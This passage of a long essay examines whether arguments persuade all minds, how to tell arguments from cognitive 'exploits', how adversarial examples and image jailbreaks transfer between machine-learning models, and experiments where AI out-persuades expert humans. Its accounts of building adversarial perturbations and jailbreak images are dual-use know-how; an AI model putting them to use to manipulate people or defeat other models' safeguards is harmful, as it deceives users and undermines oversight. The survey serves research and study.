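- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni would give up the third belief and go on buying suits. Someone else might give up the second and donate the money. Both would then be consistent, so we can't use consistency to judge which of them reflected well.

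Learning more facts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether their ideal self would have read it. An ideal self who had read it would be an egoist and grateful for the book, while one who hadn't would be an altruist and regard it as brainwashing. Two copies of one person might also end up with different values after reading all the same books, if they read them in a different order.

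We could let each person choose the procedure they now prefer, but people are often torn about that as well, and they can choose badly, for example by adopting a procedure that protects their present beliefs from any challenge. We could instead use the procedure that each person's ideal self would choose, but we would first need a procedure to find out who that self is. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help. Carlsmith points out that if someone can brainwash you into valuing only paperclips, they can probably also make you think of the brainwashing as enlightenment.

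Mitchell (2023), a constructivist in Street's tradition, departs sharply from the usual procedures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He suggests that only the values people hold during "peak experiences" should determine their moral reasons. For example, someone who watches the sunrise from the top of Kilimanjaro may feel a boundless love for all conscious creatures. Idealizing people in this way would probably make them kinder than giving them more facts would. But a person who prefers to make decisions in a calm and sceptical mood will ask why the values held in peak experiences should take priority, so the proposal still faces Carlsmith's problem.

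Carlsmith allows that many procedures may give the same answer on some points. Few plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake for him. Where the procedures differ, he thinks people must partly create their values by choosing. When a friend was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might be like the villain Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Even if every procedure led to the same values, a person could still decline to adopt them.

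### The same beliefs, motives or choices

Reflection could lead people to the same beliefs, the same motives or the same choices, and any of these can occur without the others. Sobel points out that ideal reasoners might agree on every fact about who has a reason to do what and still want completely different things. If Street is right, for example, such reasoners would all agree that Caligula has a reason to torture people, but those he targeted would still try to stop him.

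People with the same motives can also make opposing choices. If two people each want the larger slice of cake, their desires are the same in one sense, but they can't both have it. Smith's 1994 theory was about this kind of sameness, in which each person wants the same thing for themselves. The problem is more serious for parents. If a lifeboat has one place left, two perfectly rational parents might each try to get their own child into it. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines the tension between Smith's claim that ideal desires converge and his acceptance that parents have special reasons to care for their own children.

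People who want exactly the same outcome can still choose differently because they have different information. Frank Jackson describes a doctor whose patient has a serious but not fatal disease. One of two drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. A third drug would very probably cure him partially. Jackson thinks she ought to give the third drug. An ideal adviser in her place, who shared all her values but also knew all the facts, would give the complete cure.

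Finally, people can agree on what to do while differing in both beliefs and motives. For example, someone who cares about recycling might agree to stop littering if someone who cares about litter starts recycling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such deals are a more likely route to a very good future than universal moral agreement. In one of their examples, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way, and a small group of utilitarians gets all the other galaxies within reach. Each group might then have nearly everything it wants without persuading the other. But this works only if each side can tolerate what the other does in its own territory. Someone who believes that suffering is bad wherever it happens couldn't agree to let a ruler as cruel as Caligula have a galaxy.

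## Arguments and exploits of a shared cognitive architecture

Even if no argument would persuade every possible mind, one might still persuade every human. In his essay on universal arguments in Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of the argument he uses "to make people let the AI out of the box". This refers to a role-playing game in which one player poses as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. He adds in a footnote that he is only kidding, but the possibility is serious.

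Yudkowsky is right that compelling every human is philosophically different from compelling every possible mind. All humans might accept an argument because of some quirk of the human brain, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the conclusion was true. But in a population made up only of humans, nobody would notice the quirk. An input that exploited such a quirk wouldn't have to work on everyone to matter, since one that persuaded 95% of people would decide almost any vote.

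Widespread assent is often harmless, as when nearly everybody who follows a simple proof in arithmetic accepts it. The danger comes from exploits, and we can't tell whether an input is an exploit from how many people it persuades.

### Telling an exploit from an argument

Three tests can help distinguish an argument from an exploit. An input looks like an argument if it would not work equally well for the opposite conclusion (the reversal test), if it would also persuade a mind that reasons well but is built differently (the outsider test), and if it still persuades people after they learn how it works (the disclosure test).

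The proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even passes all three tests. Any two odd numbers have the form 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, so their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. Nobody can give an equally good proof that the sum is odd. An alien that understood whole numbers would presumably accept the proof, and people who learn exactly how it works become more confident in it.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to classify. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards (>—<) looks longer than the one with arrowheads (<—>). The illusion fails the reversal test, because swapping the fins makes the other line look longer.

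The illusion fails the disclosure test because assent is a matter of belief, and disclosure changes what people believe about the lines without changing how the lines look. As Amir and Firestone (2025) recount in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that one line still looks longer to people who have seen someone measure both. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted that people can learn to recognize the pattern and distrust their impression.

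Animals complicate the outsider test. In one experiment that Amir and Firestone describe, researchers trained guppies with food to swim to the longer of two lines, then showed them equal lines with fins drawn at the ends. The fish chose the line that looks longer to humans. Pigeons, parakeets and even flies also respond to the illusion, though a robot that measured each line from end to end would not be fooled. An input can evidently affect very different brains without being an argument, so the test also requires the outsider to reason well.

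Framing effects occur when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. For example, patients tend to find an operation more attractive when a surgeon says that 90% of people survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die. The surgeon can push patients either way without changing the facts, and a mind that automatically converted one percentage into the other would not be affected. The effect therefore fails the reversal and outsider tests. Disclosure helps only partly, because a patient who hears both descriptions can see that the wording shouldn't matter but still doesn't know which of their two reactions was mistaken.

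The tests' results differ most when a bias leads someone to the truth. Suppose a person hears about an uncle who smoked and died of lung cancer, and on that basis becomes certain that smoking causes cancer. A story about a grandfather who smoked until 95 might have persuaded them of the opposite, and a careful reasoner would hardly change its view because of a single case. But if we explain this to the person, they will probably look up the medical evidence and go on believing that smoking causes cancer, now with better support. The disclosure test therefore detects the exploit only if we ask whether the story alone would still convince them.

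Each test can also misjudge a case. As stated, the reversal test would wrongly reject thermometer readings. A reading of 30°C persuades us that the day is warm, and a reading of 2°C would have persuaded us equally well that it was cold. But a working thermometer doesn't show 2°C on a warm day, whereas the surgeon can choose either description of the operation whatever the survival rate. The test should instead be whether someone could have produced an equally persuasive input for the opposite conclusion with the facts unchanged. This fits Bayes's rule, under which an input that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true shouldn't change the hypothesis's odds.

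The outsider test can make a good argument look like an exploit. Intuitionists reason well and reject the classical proof about √2, but this hardly shows that the proof exploits a weakness in other mathematicians. The disclosure test can miss an exploit that also changes the person's standards. In Carlsmith's example, brainwashing leaves someone devoted to paperclips and grateful for the enlightenment. The corrected reversal test is probably the most reliable of the three, because an observer can apply it without relying on the affected person's judgement.

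### How many people share a weakness

An exploit can win over most of a population only if most people share the weakness it depends on. Some human weaknesses are nearly universal, while others affect only one person in several thousand.

The Müller-Lyer illusion was once the standard example of a weakness that varies between cultures. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed it to nearly 2,000 people around the world. According to Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?*, adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw one line as 20% longer on average, and white adults in South Africa saw it as 13–15% longer. San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa saw almost no difference. Segall's team suggested that people become susceptible by growing up among rectangular buildings, where similar patterns of lines appear at the corners of rooms.

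Researchers now widely dispute this explanation, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports. Amir and Firestone point out that Segall's team excluded participants whose answers suggested confusion or bias, which removed more than half of some samples. If the team had kept everyone, the Zulu results would have been closer to the Western ones. Many testers worked through interpreters and couldn't be sure what participants had understood, and one admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers. A 1905 study had also found that the illusion was stronger among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in Indian jungles, than among the English.

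The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India whose cataracts had apparently left them blind from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye in each child, and within hours of the eyepatches coming off, all nine judged every version of the illusion as sighted people do. The chance of all nine giving the usual answer on any one version by guessing was 1 in 512, so experience of buildings can't be necessary to see the illusion.

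But nine children are too few to establish that nobody is immune. If 28% of such children were immune, a group of nine would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The illusion is probably close to universal among humans, though its strength varies and researchers still argue about how much culture contributes to the variation.

Errors of reasoning vary much more with the circumstances. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who, as a student, had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely than the first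 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) put the same question to 361 students in California. Some worked alone, while others could talk to one or two fellow students before giving their own answers. Some stood to earn $4 for the correct answer, and the rest received $2 whatever they said. These percentages gave the wrong answer:

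| | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| In pairs | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| In threes | 25.6% | 10.4% |

Conversation helped a great deal, but the correct reasoning didn't always persuade people. If anyone who saw the answer could always convince the other two, a group of three would be wrong only when all three members would have been wrong alone. With 58.1% of students wrong alone, that would happen in about 20% of groups, but 25.6% of students in threes were wrong. So even the short argument that feminist bank tellers are all bank tellers probably fails to convince some people who hear it from a partner.

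Money had an unusually large effect in this experiment. In *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, Yechiam and Zeif (2023) pooled results from 3,276 people and found that a reward multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.4. An effect of that size would have reduced errors among the students who worked alone from 58% to about 50%, rather than to 33%.

The wording of the question also affects how many people commit the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked a similar question about Bill, a dull man who might be an accountant, play jazz, or do both. Marshall and Meins (2026) report in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* that 87% of people committed the fallacy when they ranked the possibilities. In later studies of such problems, 70% did when they rated each possibility from 0 to 100, but only 22% did when they estimated how many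 people out of 100 would fit each description. In games with poker chips, where players could calculate the chances, between 9% and 29% did.

Some people who gave the "wrong" answer may not have made a mistake. The economist Colin Camerer suggested that they might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, neither possibility includes the other, and either could be more likely.

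The weakness also seems to be partly learned. In earlier experiments by Marshall and Meins, descriptions of a character made adults and children aged 10 or 11 more likely to commit the fallacy, but didn't affect younger children this way. Perhaps people must first learn the stereotypes of bank tellers and feminists. If so, an input that relies on those stereotypes might fail with people who grew up without them, even if their brains are similar.

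A 1997 broadcast of the *Pokémon* cartoon shows how differently people can respond to the same input. The episode, shown on Japanese television on 16 December, flashed red and blue 12.5 times a second for four seconds. *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* (Tychsen and Thio, 2020) gives an estimate of 7 million children watching, of whom 685 went to hospital and 150 stayed for observation. If all 150 had seizures, the rate was about one child in 47,000. An estimate from a single prefecture was higher, at one in 5,000. Three-quarters of the children in that study had no history of epilepsy, so most had no warning that they were vulnerable.

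Far more children felt ill than had seizures. Radford and Bartholomew, in *Pokémon Contagion*, put the number with symptoms at more than 12,000 and attribute most of these cases to anxiety after dramatic news reports about the real seizures. If they are right, more children were susceptible to the news than to the flashes. But even 12,000 children would be only 0.17% of the audience.

*Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports that flashes and patterns can provoke seizures in up to one person in 4,000. The abnormal brain activity begins when excitation spreads over more than a critical area of the visual cortex, and the size of that area differs between people. Identical twins, who share far more of these details, nearly always match in whether flashing lights produce an abnormal response. These findings show that minds can share a general design and still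 differ in the details that determine their response. A seizure is not a belief, however, so these rates don't predict how many people a persuasive exploit would affect.

An attacker who knows the target can exploit a weakness that few people share. In 2016 someone used Twitter to send a flashing image to a journalist known to have epilepsy, who then had a seizure. The cartoon's makers, by contrast, weren't trying to make anyone ill, and they hadn't tested thousands of versions to find the one that affected the most viewers. The low rate of seizures is therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate search might find. Researchers have run such searches for images that fool machine-learning models.

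### Mechanisms that track reasons

Every argument works through some mechanism. Accepting a proof is as much a physical event in the brain as seeing an illusion, so we can't define an exploit as an input that acts on the brain. Arguments must differ from exploits in whether the mechanism tracks reasons, meaning that it would have responded differently if the reasons had been different. Someone checking the proof about odd numbers would have stopped at a false step, but the patient's reaction to the surgeon changes with the wording even when the reasons stay the same.

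This makes the distinction a matter of degree, because many mechanisms track reasons in some situations and not in others. Marshall and Meins give the example of assuming that a person in a police uniform is a police officer. The inference is usually good, but a thief in a stolen uniform can exploit it.

Even the Müller-Lyer illusion may depend on a sensible habit. Amir and Firestone describe a study in which researchers photographed natural landscapes and measured the distance to every point in them. Lines with outward-opening fins in the photographs tended to correspond to physically longer objects than lines with arrowheads did. Amir and Firestone don't claim that this pattern causes the illusion. But if it does, the same mechanism tracks reasons in natural landscapes and fails on textbook drawings. An input is then an exploit because it engages a mechanism in a situation where that mechanism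 is unreliable, and a persuader can choose the situation.

A deeper objection is that "tracking reasons" presupposes a shared standard of what counts as a reason. An anti-inductive mind could say that humans have a strange weakness for past experience, and that someone who persuades us a bridge is safe by mentioning a thousand safe crossings is exploiting it. It could cite the outsider test, since the argument would not persuade a mind that reasons well by anti-inductive standards. The distinction between arguments and exploits therefore can't settle a dispute between minds that disagree about what a reason is.

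Among humans, we can often avoid this problem by using standards that the affected person already accepts. Most of the students who gave the wrong answer about Linda would presumably agree that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the students who talked it over made fewer errors. Their answer conflicts with their own standards, whether or not an alien would share those standards.

Moral persuasion is harder to judge in this way. Suppose a film about slaughterhouses turns a viewer into a vegetarian. A critic might say that the film exploits disgust, and that an equally gruesome film could turn people against surgery. A defender might reply that it drew attention to suffering the viewer had been ignoring, which is a reason to stop eating meat. The two can agree about exactly how the film affected the viewer's brain and still disagree about whether it was an exploit, because they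 disagree about how much animal suffering matters. To classify the film, they would first have to settle the moral question it was meant to help answer.

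## Adversarial inputs that transfer between machine-learning models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe a classifier that labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change fails the reversal test for telling arguments from exploits, because the same method can push a picture towards a different label while the animal in it stays the same.

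Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one model also fools others its designers never examined. Researchers can try thousands of candidate exploits on models and measure exactly how each model responds, which nobody can do with people's brains. Their results are unusually detailed evidence of how far an exploit transfers between systems that share a design or a training history.

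### How tiny changes add up

Consider a very simple classifier for black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 10,000 brightness levels between 0 and 255. The classifier multiplies each level *x* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

The classifier answers "cat" if its score *s* is positive and "dog" if *s* is negative. Suppose every weight is +0.001 or −0.001, and a photograph of a cat scores +6. We darken each pixel with a positive weight by one level and brighten each pixel with a negative weight by one level. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10, to −4, so the classifier now answers "dog".

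Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. The gap between coordinated and random changes widens as pictures get larger:

| Pixels | Effect of coordinated changes | Typical effect of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which aren't linear like this one, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. They calculated how a network's error would respond to a slight change in each pixel, then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that increased the error. One network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits they altered, although people could still read them easily. When they trained the network on altered digits as well as ordinary ones, the figure fell to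 17.9%. So training can remove much of this weakness without changing a model's basic design.

### Many images or many models

An adversarial change can be general in two ways. It is universal over inputs if adding it to many different pictures fools one model, and it transfers if it fools many models. Similarly, a phrase would be universal over inputs if it made one listener agree with any speech containing it, and a speech would transfer if it won over a whole crowd. A universally compelling argument would have to transfer to every mind in the relevant class, but it would not have to make other arguments persuasive.

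Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported early evidence of transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained networks on separate sets of handwritten digits, then altered images to fool one network. A network trained on the other set misread 5.9% of these images, compared with 2–3% of images with random noise. When the researchers amplified the changes, it misread 43%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for patterns that would work across both photographs and networks. They built each pattern by going through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to change a network's label for a photograph, they added the smallest change that would do so, keeping the whole pattern within 10 brightness levels. They then added the finished pattern to 50,000 new photographs, and it changed the labels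 of 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still changed over 30% of the labels on one network.

The patterns also worked on networks they weren't designed for, changing between 39% and 74% of the labels. Some of the highest figures, about 73%, were for transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design. But all six networks sorted photographs into the same categories, so we can learn little from the experiment about models with a different task or different training data.

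### Predictive features that people don't use

Surprisingly, separately trained networks can make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so have similar weights. In one test, they altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the images to a linear one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

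A later explanation is that the models are responding to real evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the right label, whether or not people can see it. Some patterns, such as a visible tail, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are just as real but so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call these "non-robust features".

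They tested the idea by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly, so that an ordinary classifier answers "cat" but a person still clearly sees a dog, and then label it "cat". They did this for every picture in a standard set with ten categories, trained a new classifier on the results, and tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

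The new classifier learned something useful about cats, which it should not have done if the alterations were meaningless glitches. When the researchers chose each picture's new label at random, it got 63.3% of the normal pictures right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained in the usual way. In a harder version, they gave every picture from a given category the same wrong label, so the category's visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

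This explains transfer well. Models that learn from similar pictures pick up many of the same faint patterns, so an alteration that imitates one of those patterns fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled set were the ones the original adversarial examples fooled most often. But the explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns and don't transfer, and a new model trained on them learns nothing.

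Like the police uniform in the previous section, the faint patterns are usually good evidence, which is why so many models rely on them. The same exploit can therefore work on different minds because they have learned the same fact about the world, not only because they share a defect.

### Attacks that stay with one model

Adversarial inputs do not always transfer, even between models that perform the same task. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports that two models share a significant fraction of the directions in which small changes to an input cause errors, but it also constructs cases in which no adversarial inputs transfer.

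The largest set of failures comes from vision-language models, which answer in text when given a picture and a question. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 of them, using images they had designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was designed for but had little or no effect on the others, even when the models shared a vision component or language model. Images designed to work on eight models at once worked on all eight and failed on every model outside the group.

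The exceptions involved models that were almost copies. When several models had started out identical and had learned from overlapping data, an image designed for one raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. An image designed against eight such models together worked almost fully on a ninth. But one model that differed from the rest only in having two stages of training resisted even this kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they tried hard and mostly failed to find transferable images, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

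These failures to transfer are puzzling because attacks can transfer between ordinary image classifiers, and some text attacks have worked across several language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on whether an attack changes a model's input or its internal representations.

Suppose two networks always give the same output for the same input. Each turns its input into two internal numbers, but they store the numbers in opposite orders. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second number. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If we instead add 5 to the first internal number in each network, the first network's output rises by 5 and the second's doesn't change.

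Real networks use thousands of internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one network's code is a random rotation of another's, an attack on the first network's internal numbers is as likely to push the second network's output the right way as the wrong way. The average size of the effect on the second network is roughly √(2/(π*H*)) times the effect on the first, where *H* is the number of internal numbers. This is about 2.5% when *H* is 1,000.

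In another experiment, ten image classifiers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pictures transferred well between these networks, but changes to their internal representations mostly didn't, except sometimes at the first layer. Sharing a design and training data was not enough to give the networks the same internal representations.

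Gupta and colleagues think that a picture directly alters the internal code of the language part of a vision-language model, much as an implant would alter a brain's. They support this by showing that image attacks transfer between models whose internal codes are closely aligned. The explanation is plausible but a little awkward, since a picture is also an input to the whole model. By their theorem, an attack on that input would transfer if the models responded to every picture in the same way. The failure of other image attacks to transfer therefore suggests that these models respond very differently to strange pictures, even if they describe ordinary ones alike.

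### Which similarities matter most

To find out what makes transfer likely, researchers need many models that differ in controlled ways. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on faces) and five sets of training data. For each detector, they used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake images to try to make them pass as real, then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors.

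Both methods fooled the detector they were aimed at more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for the first method, AutoAttack, and 19.5% for the second, CW-EOT, which optimizes images to survive small rotations and shifts. The researchers then compared pairs of detectors that shared a characteristic with otherwise similar pairs that didn't. Sharing it raised the success rate by these numbers of percentage points:

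| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

So the best predictor depends on the method. Shared design matters most for one, while shared pretraining and data matter most for the other. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same design react similarly to small changes, while detectors with the same data learn similar cues, but they didn't measure this directly. They also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

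An attacker with many altered versions of a fake to choose from can do much better than these averages suggest. For each detector and each fake, the researchers checked whether any version made using a pool of other detectors succeeded. Even after they excluded source detectors that had the target's exact design or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images, a successful version existed 64.5% of the time. This figure is an upper limit, because a real attacker would need a way to find the version that works. The successful version can also differ between detectors, so the result doesn't show that a single image fools most of them. Similarly, most minds could each be persuaded by some argument without any one argument persuading them all.

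Transfer also depends on whether the models were trained to resist attacks. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks can transfer weakly between two models of the same design if only one is robust, but strongly between robust models of different designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that adversarial examples made with robust models fool a wider range of other models. Its explanation is that ordinary models often rely on small, peculiar details that other models don't use, whereas robust models rely more on meaningful parts of the image, which other models also use. If this is right, training a model not to rely on peculiar details can leave it with weaknesses that other models share.

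Some attacks only appear to transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that large changes can spoil a picture's content, so that many models misread it even though they share no particular weakness. A fairer test is whether the models all give the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

### Adversarial images shown to people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether images designed to fool networks would also affect people. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred pictures roughly as the human eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. The changes were as large as 32 brightness levels, so people could see them. The altered images fooled two networks outside the group between 57% and 89% of the time.

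The researchers then showed the images to 38 people, who had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Each image appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which spoils a picture about as much but hardly affects the networks. Most participants made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the controls, including 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs.

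In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the answer the researchers intended more than half the time, so the changes had done more than make the pictures harder to see.

People with unlimited time to look were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Unhurried people may be more robust because the brain has feedback connections that let it re-examine a picture, which these networks lacked. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that nobody can find by searching on networks of this kind.

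*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) begins with an experiment that has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 study, and probably the same data. The adversarial changes raised people's error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down changes.

Their later experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments. In one, participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture, such as an omelette, and said which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other to push them towards a different answer. Across the three experiments, people chose the version the networks favoured about 53% to 57%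 of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

With the smallest changes to the images, people in the omelette experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to create the images. The effect on people was reliable but small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The set-up also magnified it, because people comparing two nearly identical pictures have almost nothing else to go on. Participants could make the predicted choice without believing that the omelette was a cat, and they made few mistakes when they simply had to say what was in an altered picture.

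The experiments also bear on whether people and networks share a design or a source of information. Veerabadran and colleagues made images with two types of network, one loosely modelled on the visual system of primates and one adapted from language processing. Images from both types influenced people, but in direct comparisons participants found those from the less brain-like network more convincing. The researchers conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits the idea that systems exposed to the same evidence can develop the same weaknesses.

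Psychologists have disagreed about how deep the similarity goes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could often predict how a machine would label an image designed to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. Many participants seemed to be making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. This criticism weakens the 2019 finding more than the later one, because participants in 2019 interpreted obviously odd images, whereas the later study measured whether subtle changes swayed people's choices.

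### Whether models come to represent the world alike

Transfer might become more common as AI improves. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, regardless of their design, their training data, or whether they learn from pictures or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. It resembles rational convergence, but it is an empirical claim about how models organize information, not about which conclusions they reach.

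We can compare two models' representations locally or globally. A local measure tests whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. A global measure compares all the distances between items. Suppose one model places "cat" 1 unit from "dog" and 5 from "truck", while another places it 1 unit from "dog" and 50 from "truck". Both models have "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat", but they differ on the distance to "truck".

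Gröger and colleagues criticized the evidence for the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Models with more internal numbers score as more similar on some measures even if they have nothing in common. Models with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to look better by chance. After Gröger and colleagues estimated and corrected for chance similarity, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. They proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on these local relationships.

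*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in more than scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues then argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can remove the signal of global convergence when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

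Other critics accept that models are similar but question the cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models of widely different sizes and found that untrained models, with random settings, had more similar representations than trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so much of the resemblance must come from their common design. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the early processing of the input and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real convergence would not show that the models had found a single underlying reality, because they might share spurious patterns.

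If models do converge, good arguments and exploits should both transfer more easily between them. Agreement among the models would then be weaker evidence that their conclusion is true, since one misleading input could have led them all to it.

### From similar models to all possible minds

The experiments give some support to the fear that an exploit could spread through a population with a common origin. Humans share a basic brain design, an evolutionary history and a lot of experience, and similarities of all three kinds made transfer between detectors more likely. But the vision-language models shared whole components, and attacks built against one still mostly failed on the others, so a common origin makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. People also differ in ways that may matter, and unlike an image classifier, they can take a second look or ask someone else.

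Even perfect transfer within a group of models would reveal very little about all possible minds. Suppose one altered image fooled all 60 deepfake detectors. If the 60 were a random sample from a larger population, we could be about 95% confident that the image would fool at least 95% of that population, but we couldn't conclude that it would fool all of it. The 60 detectors came from six designs that people invented and data that people collected, so at best they represent other detectors of the same kind rather than all possible minds.

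Exceptions are also easy to construct. A classifier that labels every picture "panda" is useless, but no adversarial change will alter its answer. A more capable system could store a copy of the altered image and refuse to classify anything that matches it. This is a version of the gray man that engineers might want to build, and it works against any particular image, however many other models that image has fooled.

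The difference between models and human minds matters more in practice, because someone who wanted to exploit people could first search for inputs that work on AI models and then hope that they transfer. For images this has worked only weakly, and slightly shifting people's preference between two pictures of omelettes is very different from changing a belief. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how far AI systems can change what people believe.

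## Measured persuasion of people and AI agents

In recent tests of political persuasion, AI systems outdid expert humans but still failed to convince about half of the people who had started out opposed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

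The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of winning. Some were the top performers in a tournament that began with 1,154 people. Others were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue for best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still did better than every group. The shifts below are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group:

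| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
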